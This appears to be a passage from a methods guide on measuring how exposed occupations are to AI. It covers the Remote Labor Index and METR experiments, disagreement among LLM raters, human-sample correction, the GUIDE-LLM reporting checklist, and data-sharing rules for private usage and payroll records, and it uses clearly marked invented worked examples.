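Rescoring everything with a newer model only partly fixes outdated scores, because a different model also applies the same rubric differently. Some researchers instead score occupations at several stages of AI capability. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 index by Dominski and Lee that uses five, from narrow machine learning to AI agents. Readers can then choose the stage that matches the AI of their time, provided the researchers say what a system at each stage can do.

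### Tests on real work

Researchers can also give AI a piece of real work and see whether anyone would accept what it produces. Early tests of this kind had sharply different results. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) cite GDPval, an OpenAI test in which AI beat experts more than half the time in certain occupations, and the Remote Labor Index, in which agents could automate less than 3% of projects. They attribute part of the difference to each team having built its own tasks.

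The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, covers 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including 3D models, videos, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The index excludes physical work and anything that requires direct contact with the client, such as tutoring.

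*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a best score of 2.5% at the launch in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. According to Hinchcliffe, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in the comparisons Anthropic published with it on November 9, against 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of the rise between launch and July. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the newer setup, which gives agents up to 24 hours per project, a Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticizes the work until it approves or the money runs out. The spending cap was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which needed more money to finish because of its higher prices. The $150 cap is three-quarters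 of the price of the median project. The center publishes all this, so outsiders can see that 2.5% and 15.8% measure different combinations of model, software and money. Readers need the same details to interpret the 41.3%.

Studies should also disclose who or what evaluated the AI's work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, tuned to agree with human evaluators on older models, it passed 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5, while humans had passed 6.25%. One of GPT-5.5's deliverables included an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the underlying 3D model was crude, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

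Giving partial credit can make the same kind of system look much closer to a human worker. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against the rubric for these tasks. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest two, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results are compatible because a model can earn partial credit for work that a person still has to finish.

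Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a similar test to go along with real usefulness. But they say high scores would not show that AI can replace a whole digital profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

Outside software, a study that assumes AI can do tasks up to a maximum length, such as "work that takes a person up to four hours", is probably excluding the wrong tasks. Tests on software and research tasks suggest that longer tasks are harder for AI, but this pattern is much weaker across other work. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, a task that takes ten times as long has a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall with length at all. Current models finish some coding in minutes that would take a person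 hours, yet fail to transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional.

### Two experiments with software developers

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the best-known experiment whose result depends on the AI tools used. Joel Becker, Nate Rush, Elizabeth Barnes and David Rein recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they already knew well. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

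When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The paper's title, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, includes both the date of the AI and the kind of developer, which the shorter summary "AI slows programmers down" omits.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks where they most wanted its help.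 METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It decided to redesign the experiment.

The tools improved, but the mix of participants and tasks also changed, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure progress in AI alone. Readers can see this only because METR published the design along with the percentages.

### A tool list that others can rerun

Somerstep and colleagues provide a tool list that outsiders can use. They went through every connector (software that lets an AI model operate other software) in the online directory Smithery. They then matched O\*NET tasks to the connectors most likely to help, and used a language model to write workplace requests, each with an answer key listing the tools an agent should call. Their test covers nine occupations, 130 tasks, 100 connectors and over 1,000 tools. They name the model (Kimi-k2.5) and the software that ran it (OpenAI's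 agents kit), and their code is public.

The agent made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. Kimi-k2.5 simulated the tools and, where the test called for one, the user. This makes the test easy to rerun, but weaker evidence of how an agent would perform with a real accounting program. Somerstep and colleagues also found that their connectors covered at most 33% of the software named in O\*NET. Every study that assumes a set of tools could report a figure like this. Because an online directory can change, researchers should save a dated copy of the list.

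A tool list should also include the records the AI could open. Wan and colleagues found that, apart from chatbots' built-in limits, privacy rules and companies' proprietary systems were the main barriers to larger time savings.

A capability assumption with its tool list can fit in one paragraph. The study and its results below are invented:

> We rated what AI could do on December 1, 2026. Raters assumed a worker with Claude Fable 5.2 in standard mode, web search, and access to the employer's email and shared documents but not its customer database. A task counts as exposed if this setup cuts the worker's time by at least half, including time spent checking the output, and the person who receives the work would accept it as equal to the worker's own. AI costs may not exceed $5 per task. Raters did not consider software that did not yet exist. We found that 28% of tasks are exposed. The share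 is 41% if we require only a 25% time saving, and 39% if we keep the original threshold but let the AI open the customer database. These percentages are not forecasts. Our data file lists each tool with its version and settings.

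## Documenting ratings made by people or AI models

Once researchers have a task list and a capability assumption, they need a person or an AI model to label thousands of tasks. Two raters using the same rubric will label some tasks differently, so the choice of rater can affect the results, just as the choice of task list or time threshold can. Readers therefore need to know who or what rated the tasks and how much the results depend on that choice.

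For *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues collected ratings from both people and GPT-4. The two agreed on 66% of O\*NET's 2,087 work activities, according to *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026). The published averages imply that people marked about 53% of tasks as not exposed, 15% as directly exposed and 32% as exposed with added software, compared with 44%, 14% and 42% for GPT-4. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 39% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore about 0.44. This figure is rough, because the averages cover tasks and the 66% covers activities, but it suggests moderate agreement at best.

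### One rubric, several models

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, apply the *GPTs are GPTs* rubric to identical tasks. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across the models, a 3.6-fold difference, and they agreed on only 57% to 73% of labels.

Yin and colleagues then ran the same difference-in-differences comparison with each model's scores. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model did the rating. For counties, one set of scores gave a statistically significant negative effect, while another gave a positive effect that was not significant. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the study, reports that Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. A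 disagreement like that could greatly change the exposure scores of counties with many accountants.

Summaries of the study disagree about what it measured. Yin's own article for IZA World of Labor describes 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. Northwestern University describes that range as the share of the average job's tasks, and gives 3% to 51% as the range for high-risk occupations. The IZA article also says that one model's scores predicted employment gains, but omits that the gain was not statistically significant. Anyone citing the study should say which quantity they mean.

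Yin and colleagues recommend that any study using AI-generated scores report results from several models. They also object that the method is circular, since it uses AI to measure AI's own reach. Records of actual AI use don't remove the problem. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that an employment estimate changed by a factor of 1.9 when they changed only the source of the usage records.

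### Why rankings hold up better than levels

Henseke and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They took 44 general work tasks from British worker surveys, such as writing long documents or persuading people, and paired each with 25 occupation groups, giving 1,100 task-occupation cells. Three versions of Google's Gemini, five of OpenAI's GPT, and GLM 5.2 rated every cell. Each model estimated the probability that AI could cut the time a task takes by at least 25%, alone, with added software, or with image capabilities. The researchers then weighted the ratings by how important each surveyed worker said the task was.

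The nine models ranked the cells similarly, with pairwise correlations from 0.74 to 0.92, but their estimates of how exposed jobs are differed widely. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another.

Averaging explains much of this difference. For a single cell, 72% of the variance between raters is specific to the combination of model and cell. For example, one model might give unusually high ratings to sales tasks in retail, and another to planning tasks in construction. A job's score averages over many tasks, so many of these differences cancel out. A model's general strictness doesn't cancel out, because it moves every job's score in the same direction. A shift that applies to all jobs doesn't affect their ranks, but it can change how many score above a fixed threshold.

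The shift doesn't have to be large. Average exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 across the nine models. Suppose job scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, close to the 0.105 that Henseke and colleagues report for their benchmark rater. About 2% of jobs would then score above 0.5 if the average were 0.29, and about 34% if it were 0.46. Differences in strictness alone would therefore produce most of the observed range.

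Henseke and colleagues use percentile ranks in all their later analyses for this reason. However, ranks don't show how many jobs are highly exposed, which is what most people want to know. It is also risky to single out individual occupations by rank. Media professionals ranked third of 78 occupations on average, but anywhere from 1st to 15th depending on the model. The three lowest-ranked occupations, all in manual work, stayed among the lowest eight under every model.

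The team also measured which changes to the rating process change the ranking most. Here, a reliability of 1 means that two sets of ratings put the cells in the same order.

| What differs between two ratings | Reliability of one rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed only, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed only, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
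| Vendor | 0.756 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |

Checking whether one model gives the same ratings across five runs tests the least important source of variation. Comparing models from different companies isn't enough either, because two versions of Gemini can differ just as much.

### Do newer models agree more?

Northwestern reports that the models' rankings in the Yin study barely correlate, which is hard to reconcile with the correlations of 0.74 and above in the British study. The form of the question may explain part of the gap. The 2023 rubric makes a rater choose one label per task, so a different judgment on a borderline task changes its score by a half or a whole point, whereas the British study asked for probabilities, which let a model express doubt. When Henseke and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the 2023 rubric, its ranking correlated at only 0.57 with its ranking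 under the main prompt, lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. Part of that drop arises because scores with three possible values produce many ties.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, found much closer agreement among three recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Their ratings measured something different, which was how feasible it would be to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for good results. Each model scored 17,951 tasks on eight ten-point scales. Occupation scores from the main model correlated at 0.971 and 0.965 with those from the other two, and task scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.90. The models' average scores were also close, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100.

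These correlations probably overstate how well the models agree on hard cases. The main model gave 43.9% of tasks a score of zero because they need a physical body, and the models agreed on that yes-or-no question for about 94% to 95% of tasks. Agreement on clearly physical tasks, such as a dishwasher's, raises the correlations but is weak evidence of agreement on office work. The result is encouraging for researchers who use detailed scales, but it doesn't show that newer models would agree on the 2023 labels.

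### The error that every rater shares

Henseke and colleagues write the score that rater $r$ gives to cell $c$ as a sum of four parts:

$$G_c(r) = G_c^* + b_c + \delta_c(r) + u_c(r)$$

$G_c^*$ is the true exposure, which nobody observes. $b_c$ is any error common to all raters. $\delta_c(r)$ is the systematic bias of one rater, which models from the same vendor or of the same version may share. $u_c(r)$ is noise specific to that rater and that cell, including random variation between runs.

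Suppose a task has a true exposure of 0.40 and three models share an error of +0.10. The models also have individual biases of +0.06, −0.05 and −0.01, and noise of +0.02, −0.03 and +0.01, so their scores are 0.58, 0.42 and 0.50. The average is 0.50 because the individual biases and noise cancel out but the shared error remains. Adding a hundred more models with the same shared error would not remove it.

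Averaging ratings from several models improves reliability but does not remove mistakes the models share. Henseke and colleagues calculate a reliability of 0.75 for one rating, 0.90 for the average of three and 0.96 for the average of nine, so most of the gain comes from the first few models. These figures account only for errors that differ between raters. If the models share a mistake, they agree on it, and their agreement counts as reliability.

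Language models may share the same errors because they learn from overlapping text, including many articles about which jobs AI threatens. People read the same articles, so replacing models with human raters might not remove these errors. In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Rai (2026) argues that scores built on human or model judgments, including those in *GPTs are GPTs*, largely capture how cognitive a job is, and recommends that studies using them control for this. If Rai is right, a study without this control could attribute to AI a change that affected desk jobs in general.

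Outside evidence can partly validate ratings. In the British surveys, workers in higher-scoring jobs were more likely to report using AI, even after the researchers accounted for nine older exposure measures. But workers who have read that AI can help with problem solving may be quicker to describe their problem-solving software as AI. Henseke and colleagues say they can't establish from their panel whether a shared error exists or how large it is.

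Rating more tasks doesn't reduce rater error. Messing (2026) shows in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the usual confidence intervals for model-made labels ignore the choice of model and prompt, so they shrink as items are added even though the error from those choices stays the same. In a safety benchmark he analyzed, the choice of AI judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. These proportions may differ for exposure scores, but researchers could find the sources of their own variation by running a small pilot with several models and prompts. Using three judges and three prompts cut the benchmark's standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A far larger design cost 120 times as much and reduced the standard error by only another 5%.

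### Carrying the disagreement into the result

Once several raters have scored the tasks, researchers can run the whole analysis once per rater and report every estimate. Henseke and colleagues treat that list as the main evidence. For a one-line summary they borrow a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin published for studies with missing data, where researchers fill the gaps several times and combine the results:

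$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

$T$ is the total variance of the combined estimate, $W$ is the average of the squared standard errors, $B$ is the variance of the estimates across raters, and $m$ is the number of raters.

Take an invented study in which three raters lead to estimated employment effects of −0.04, −0.01 and +0.02, each with a standard error of 0.01. The calculation goes as follows:

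1. The combined estimate is the average, −0.01.
2. $W$ is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001.
3. The estimates lie 0.03, 0 and 0.03 from the average. Their squares sum to 0.0018, and dividing by $m - 1 = 2$ gives $B$ = 0.0009.
4. $T$ is 0.0001 + 4/3 × 0.0009 = 0.0013, and its square root, the combined standard error, is about 0.036.
5. The raters contribute 0.0012 of the 0.0013, or 92% of the variance.

A paper using only the first rater would have reported a loss four standard errors below zero, while one using only the third would have reported a gain two standard errors above zero. The combined estimate is far too uncertain to support either conclusion.

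Rubin's formula is only a rule of thumb here. Henseke and colleagues point out that their nine models aren't a random sample from any defined population of models, so the interval has no guaranteed coverage. Three raters are also very few for estimating a spread. Studies should therefore report the combined figure only alongside the separate estimates.

Their two applications show how much the effect of rater choice can vary. The first follows the pay of 279,709 British employees in 89 occupation groups. It compares occupations one interquartile range apart in the exposure ranking (roughly the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). Relative to 2022, pay in the more exposed occupation was about 2% lower compared with the less exposed one from 2023 to early 2026. The estimated decline was between 1.8% and 2.2% for all nine raters, and differences between raters contributed only about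 5% of the variance. The finding is robust to the choice of rater, but it isn't evidence that AI caused the decline, because the pay gap had been narrowing since before ChatGPT.

The second application uses about 1.25 million counts of new online job adverts by occupation, area and quarter. Adverts for more exposed occupations fell after 2022 whichever of the nine raters' scores were used. After the researchers controlled for how easily each occupation can be done from home, a rival explanation for the decline, the scores from seven raters gave a significant increase and those from two gave a small decrease. The combined estimate was indistinguishable from zero, and differences between raters accounted for 98% of the variance. A researcher using only one rater could have published a precise positive effect or no effect, depending on the rater.

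Two features of the data explain the contrast between the job-advert and pay estimates. The first is sample size. The job-advert dataset is so large that each rater's own estimate has a standard error of about 0.01, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from disagreement between raters. The pay estimate has more ordinary sampling error, and the raters' estimates cluster tightly. The second is the overlap between exposure and suitability for remote work, which correlate at 0.82 across occupations. The models largely agree on that shared part, so removing it leaves an estimate that depends on the part of the scores where they differ.

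The share of variance due to raters is therefore not enough to judge a result. In the job-advert analysis, it was already 92% before the remote-work adjustment, yet all nine estimates had the same sign and the combined estimate was significant. Readers need the list of estimates as well as the share.

### Checking a sample by hand

A human-checked sample can show how accurate a model's labels are, while comparing models shows only how much they disagree. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) argue in *Large Language Models* that researchers need such a sample when they use model labels to estimate a relationship between variables, because without one they can't tell how large the errors are or whether the errors follow a pattern. In applications to finance and political economy, changing only the model or the prompt altered the size, sign and statistical significance of their estimates.

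Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that a model can be right 95% of the time and still bias a result if its errors are related to the variables under study. For example, a model might overrate tasks' exposure to AI only in occupations where hiring had already slowed because of interest rates. These errors would make AI look responsible for the slowdown.

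For a simple average, a study can correct the model's figure by subtracting its average error on a sample that people also rated. Suppose a model labels all 18,000 tasks on a list and marks 30% as exposed. People then rate a random 400 of the tasks without seeing the model's labels. They mark 108 (27%) as exposed, while the model marked 124 of the same 400 (31%). The model's figure is 4 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected figure for the whole list is 30 − 4 = 26%.

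The model's labels can still make the estimate more precise after this correction. If the people and the model disagreed on 40 of the 400 tasks, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.2 points from the human ratings alone. Ludwig and colleagues apply the same idea to regressions, using the human sample to correct for how the model's errors relate to the other variables. They find that the combined estimate is often more precise than one from the human sample alone.

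Correcting several models against the same sample should also bring their average ratings closer together, because each correction uses the same human ratings as its standard. This could make it safer to update old scores with a newer model. According to Northwestern University, the Yin team warns that the new scores would otherwise be biased relative to the old ones. If researchers keep a fixed set of human-rated tasks, they can compare each new rater against it, though people would have to rate the set again whenever the assumption about what AI can do changes.

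The method requires a random sample, or at least one drawn with known probabilities, that researchers haven't already used to tune the prompt. The sample must also be large enough for its purpose. Four hundred tasks can correct an economy-wide average, but they can't correct scores for individual occupations because they amount to fewer than one task per occupation.

Correct labels are hardest to define in exposure research. Ludwig and colleagues assume that researchers have a labeling procedure they would be satisfied to use on every item if money and time allowed, such as careful reading by an expert. That works for deciding whether a law concerns health policy, because the answer is in the text. But a task description doesn't state whether AI can halve the time the task takes, so human raters, like AI models, have to estimate it. Mouchel and colleagues believe that no true exposure labels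 currently exist.

Using a sample of human judgments to correct a model's ratings would move them toward what people believe, including any mistaken beliefs that people and the model share. The better standard would be timed trials in which workers do a random sample of tasks with and without AI. These would be expensive, and long tasks would be hard to include, but they are the only check described here that measures time saved directly. Researchers who can only afford expert opinion should say that their scores estimate expert opinion.

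### What GUIDE-LLM covers

The GUIDE-LLM checklist is the closest thing to a ready-made form for documenting an AI rater. Feuerriegel and colleagues started with 29 candidate items, which 68 experts rated and 80 experts then voted on, and ended with 14. Invited experts who completed both rounds could become co-authors, so the panel and the author list overlap. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

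Most of the 14 items are directly useful for exposure scores. *GUIDE-LLM*, in version 1.1 of the form, includes these:

- the model's exact version and the date of access, since "ChatGPT" or "GPT-4" can refer to several different models
- the means of access, the settings and the number of runs
- any memory of earlier conversations, which could let one rating influence the next
- the exact prompts, including how researchers changed them after seeing early output
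- human validation, including who the reviewers were, how they chose the cases, how they settled disagreements and how often they agreed
- the handling of unusable answers
- researchers' financial or professional ties to companies with an interest in language models

The validation item would work just as well for studies in which people do all the rating. Readers need to know how many raters there were, what they knew about the job and about AI, whether they worked independently and how often they agreed. GUIDE-LLM doesn't apply to such studies, so there is no standard place to report this information.

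The form's main weakness for exposure scores is that it leaves too much optional. Researchers can complete it even if they answer "No" to human validation. Comparison with other models is optional, though the British results suggest it is the most informative test a researcher can run cheaply. Researchers also don't have to explain why they chose a model or address the risk that it saw the test material in training. The *GPTs are GPTs* scores have been public for years, so a new model that reproduces them may have seen them in training.

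The form also has no item on what happens after the labeling, so researchers could complete all of it without telling readers that their employment estimate changes sign with another rater. Feuerriegel and colleagues add that reporting a model's settings doesn't guarantee full reproducibility, because outputs can vary even at the least random setting and companies can withdraw a model without notice. Researchers should therefore keep every raw rating, so that others can check the later steps even if the model is no longer available.

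### Ratings based on retrieved evidence

In a May 2026 position paper, Mouchel and colleagues object to asking a model for a rating based only on its training. They call for ratings that are reproducible and supported by outside evidence and reasoning that others can inspect.

To show that this is feasible, they had three open-weight models rate every occupation-task pair in O\*NET 30.2 in two ways. In one, the models were given no outside evidence. In the other, they were given O\*NET's survey data on working conditions and any material relevant to the task that software had found in a search of about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts. Anyone can download and run these models, so an outsider can repeat the ratings without depending on a company's servers.

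The evidence made the labels much more stable. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of labels without evidence and fewer than 1.6% with it. The evidence also led the models to mark more tasks as not exposed. In a sample of 200 cases where the two methods disagreed, a majority of five human judges preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% and the other label in 24.3%. The abstract gives the first figure as over 72%. The judges were all from the research group, and their agreement was modest (kappa = 0.36).

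Stability across runs is weaker support for the labels than it seems, because every run reads the same articles. This should make the labels agree more whether or not the articles are right. If press coverage exaggerates what AI can do, the exaggeration will affect all the ratings, making it a common error in the sense above. Mouchel and colleagues recognize that news coverage is uneven and that there is little evidence to retrieve for many physical occupations.

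Evidence-based scores also correlated somewhat better with Claude use, by 3.5% to 9.2% depending on the model, and were closer to it. This is encouraging, but usage is a poor test of capability because people may not use AI for tasks it could do.

The proposal and GUIDE-LLM complement each other. Readers can see why a model marked a particular task as exposed if they can inspect its reasoning, but not from a list of settings. However, the proposed standards don't call for having people check a random sample of ratings or for reporting results from several raters, although the experiment used three models. A careful exposure study should do both.

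### What a complete entry might look like

A study might document its raters as follows. The study and its figures are invented, and the third model is the one from the correction example above.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raters | Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, accessed December 1–3, 2026; exact version names in the data file |
| Prompt and settings | Full prompt in the appendix; one task per request, no memory, three runs per task; we did not change the prompt after seeing results |
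| Agreement between models | Same label on 71% to 78% of tasks; occupation ranks correlate at 0.83 to 0.90 |
| Tasks exposed | 24%, 39% and 30%, in the order of the models above |
| Human check | 400 random tasks, each rated by two people who have done the job and did not see the models' labels; kappa 0.52; a third person settled disagreements |
| Tasks exposed after correction | 27%, 28% and 26% |
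| Effect on employment, by rater | −0.9, −1.0 and −1.4 percentage points, each with a standard error of 0.4 |
| Combined effect | −1.1 points, standard error 0.5; raters contribute 37% of the variance |
| What the check cannot show | The human raters judged time savings and did not time the tasks, so we cannot rule out an error that people and models share |
| Ties to AI companies | None |

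## Sharing data and code when the data are private

To recompute a study's result, readers need more than descriptions of the tasks, tools and raters. They also need the data, the code that processed them and instructions for running the code, which economists together call a replication package. These packages are hard to assemble for studies of AI and work because much of the best evidence is in AI companies' usage logs and in payroll records, which their owners keep private.

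### What a replication package holds

In December 2022, the data editors of several economics journals agreed on a common *Data and Code Availability Standard*, which has 16 rules. According to *Launching DCAS* (2022), by the Data Editor of the American Economic Association (AEA), they represented the journals of the AEA and the Royal Economic Society, as well as the Review of Economic Studies, the Canadian Journal of Economics and Economic Inquiry. The AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, last revised in February 2026, sets out the same requirements in more detail.

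| Item | What authors must provide | Example from an exposure study |
|---|---|---|
| Data availability statement | Where the data came from and how an independent researcher can get them, including limits, cost and waiting time | O\*NET version; how to apply for the employment records |
| Raw data | The files as the researchers received or collected them | The task list as downloaded; every rating as the model returned it |
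| Analysis data | The cleaned files behind the results, unless others can easily rebuild them | One row per occupation and month, with exposure and employment |
| Cleaning code | Programs that turn raw data into analysis data | Task weights, crosswalk, dropped occupations |
| Analysis code | Programs that produce the results | The difference-in-differences estimate |
| README | Software, hardware, running time, instructions, and which program produces which table | A warning that the rating step needs a paid AI account |
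| License | Terms that let strangers reuse the files for replication | Permission to rerun and adapt the rating code |

Authors must write the availability statement even if they deposit every file, since a file doesn't show where it came from. Other rules cover variable labels, dataset citations, survey questions, ethics approval and trial registration. The README must also list anything the authors left out.

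Authors have to deposit their cleaning code even when they can't share the raw data. This may be the most useful rule for exposure studies, because the code contains the weights and the crosswalk and shows which occupations the researchers dropped. An outsider can read it to see exactly what they did to a payroll file without opening the file.

The package also has to be stored somewhere permanent. In *Reproducibility Tutorial*, Vilhuber (2025), the AEA's data editor, writes that websites and the code-sharing site GitHub are not acceptable for preservation, and that code belongs in a trusted repository. An author can change or delete a GitHub page at any time.

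### When authors can't publish the data

The AEA accepts papers on private data if valid constraints outside the authors' control prevent publication. The authors must then do four things:

1. Keep the data and code for at least five years after publication.
2. Give reasonable help to people who ask for clarification or try to replicate the work.
3. Publish the code.
4. Publicly document the source of the data, with contact information.

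A promise to share data "upon request" is generally not enough if the authors decide who gets them, because they could refuse the person most likely to find a mistake. Vilhuber describes the principle as access that is not exclusive to the authors. The owner of the data should decide who gets access, and may still turn people away.

In rare cases the data editor and the journal editor can relax a condition, and the article then has to say so. Even then, the authors must tell the data editor where the data came from before the paper is accepted. Vilhuber calls leaving a company unnamed a grey zone, because contracts sometimes forbid researchers to name it. He requires authors to describe, without exception, how they got access to the data and how they processed them.

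The Social Science Data Editors' *Data and Code Availability Statements* offers sample wording taken from economics articles. A statement for an invented study of payroll records might read:

> The records belong to Harbor Payroll, which let us use them under an agreement that forbids us to share them. Other researchers can apply to its research office for access (contact in the README). Approval took us seven months and cost $6,000, and the company may refuse. Harbor has agreed to keep our extract, which covers 1.2 million workers, until December 2031. Harbor could remove client names from our draft but could not change our findings. We deposited all our code, the task list, the ratings, the crosswalk, and employment totals by occupation group and month. Readers can recalculate the exposure scores and the main estimate from these files, but can't repeat the step from individual records to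 monthly totals.

Harbor's promise to keep the extract matters because the authors can't preserve data they don't hold. If the company deletes its old records, the five-year rule has little effect.

### Usage logs from AI companies

The two most detailed public sources on observed use are Anthropic's Economic Index and *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's study of 200,000 US conversations with its Copilot chatbot in 2024. Both companies publish totals but keep the conversations private. The payroll processor ADP also keeps its records private, and the best-known public figures drawn from them are on a dashboard run by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab with ADP Research.

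| Source | Public | Withheld | What an outsider can recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | Counts and shares by O\*NET task, kind of use and place | Conversations; small groups | Comparisons between tasks, occupations and countries |
| *Working with AI* | Usage and success measures for each work activity; occupation scores; prompts | Conversations | Occupation scores, including under other cut-offs |
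| ADP records on the Stanford dashboard | Employment charts; methods; the exposure scores used | Records of workers and firms | The sorting of occupations into exposure groups, but no employment trend |

Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) describes the January release, which covers one week in November 2025. Each row gives one number for one place and category, such as the share of a country's conversations that match a particular O\*NET task. The processed files leave out countries with fewer than 200 conversations and regions with fewer than 100. Use through the API, which businesses connect to their own software, appears only as a worldwide total. Anthropic licenses the data for reuse. Since the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the company has sampled continuously and published monthly figures, so one unusual week matters less.

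An outsider can use these files to rebuild a ranking of occupations or compare two countries, but can't check how Claude read each conversation and matched it to a task. Someone who asks for a summary of a lease could be a rental agent at work or a tenant at home. The outsider sees only totals, so they can't tell whether Claude classified that conversation correctly.

Microsoft's release allows more recomputation, because Tomlinson and colleagues published the parts of their score as well as the result. They score occupation $i$ by adding up its work activities $j$:

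$$a_i = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005]\; c_j\, s_j\, w_{ij}$$

$f_j$ is the activity's share of Copilot use, and the bracket equals 1 if that share is at least 0.05% and 0 otherwise. $c_j$ is the share of conversations involving the activity in which Copilot completed the task, $s_j$ is the share in which it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity, and $w_{ij}$ is the activity's importance to the occupation. The final score is the average of two scores, one for what users wanted and one for what the AI did.

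Suppose an invented rental agent answers customers' questions, writes advertisements and inspects buildings, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. These activities make up 0.9%, 0.07% and 0.01% of Copilot use. If Copilot completes 80% of the customer conversations and helps broadly in half of them, that activity adds 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16 to the agent's score. With figures of 90% and 60%, advertisements add 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.162. Inspections fall below the cut-off for share of use and add nothing, so the agent scores about 0.32. Raising the cut-off to 0.1% would exclude advertisements too, leaving 0.16. Anyone can test other cut-offs on the real occupations without reading a conversation. Tomlinson and colleagues report that the order of occupations is robust to the choice of cut-off, but the scores depend strongly on it.

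The labeling again remains hidden. On a sample of conversations, GPT-4o's choice of work activities agreed with human choices at a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.51 between two people. Publishing that figure partly makes up for not publishing the conversations. Outsiders could also run Microsoft's prompts on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two researchers, one of them Tomlinson, did this for the classifier that judges whether Copilot finished a task. The classifier agreed weakly with people (0.12 and 0.29), but people also agreed weakly with each other (0.25).

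Checking the scores matters more now that others have built on them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has begun to use them in its AI exposure categories, according to Tomlinson and colleagues. Microsoft's public files are also on GitHub, which would not satisfy Vilhuber. Putting a dated copy in a trusted repository would fix that with little effort.

OpenAI also publishes totals. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, but only from accounts that individuals generally manage themselves, so it provides little information about workplaces where the employer supplies ChatGPT.

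### Payroll records from ADP

ADP provides payroll services to firms with over 26 million US workers. The Stanford dashboard, which updates the study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses records from 25,000 firms that stayed with ADP for five years. Together, these firms employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. The lab says that this sample represents neither the US labor market nor all of ADP's clients.

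The exposure scores and the crosswalk are public, so an outsider can rebuild the five exposure groups. The lab gives every occupation equal weight when it forms them, so the most exposed fifth of occupations holds 38.3% of the sample's workers and the least exposed fifth holds 6.4%. An outsider might reasonably prefer groups with equal numbers of workers, and could approximate them from public employment figures. But only someone with the payroll records could measure how employment changed in the new groups.

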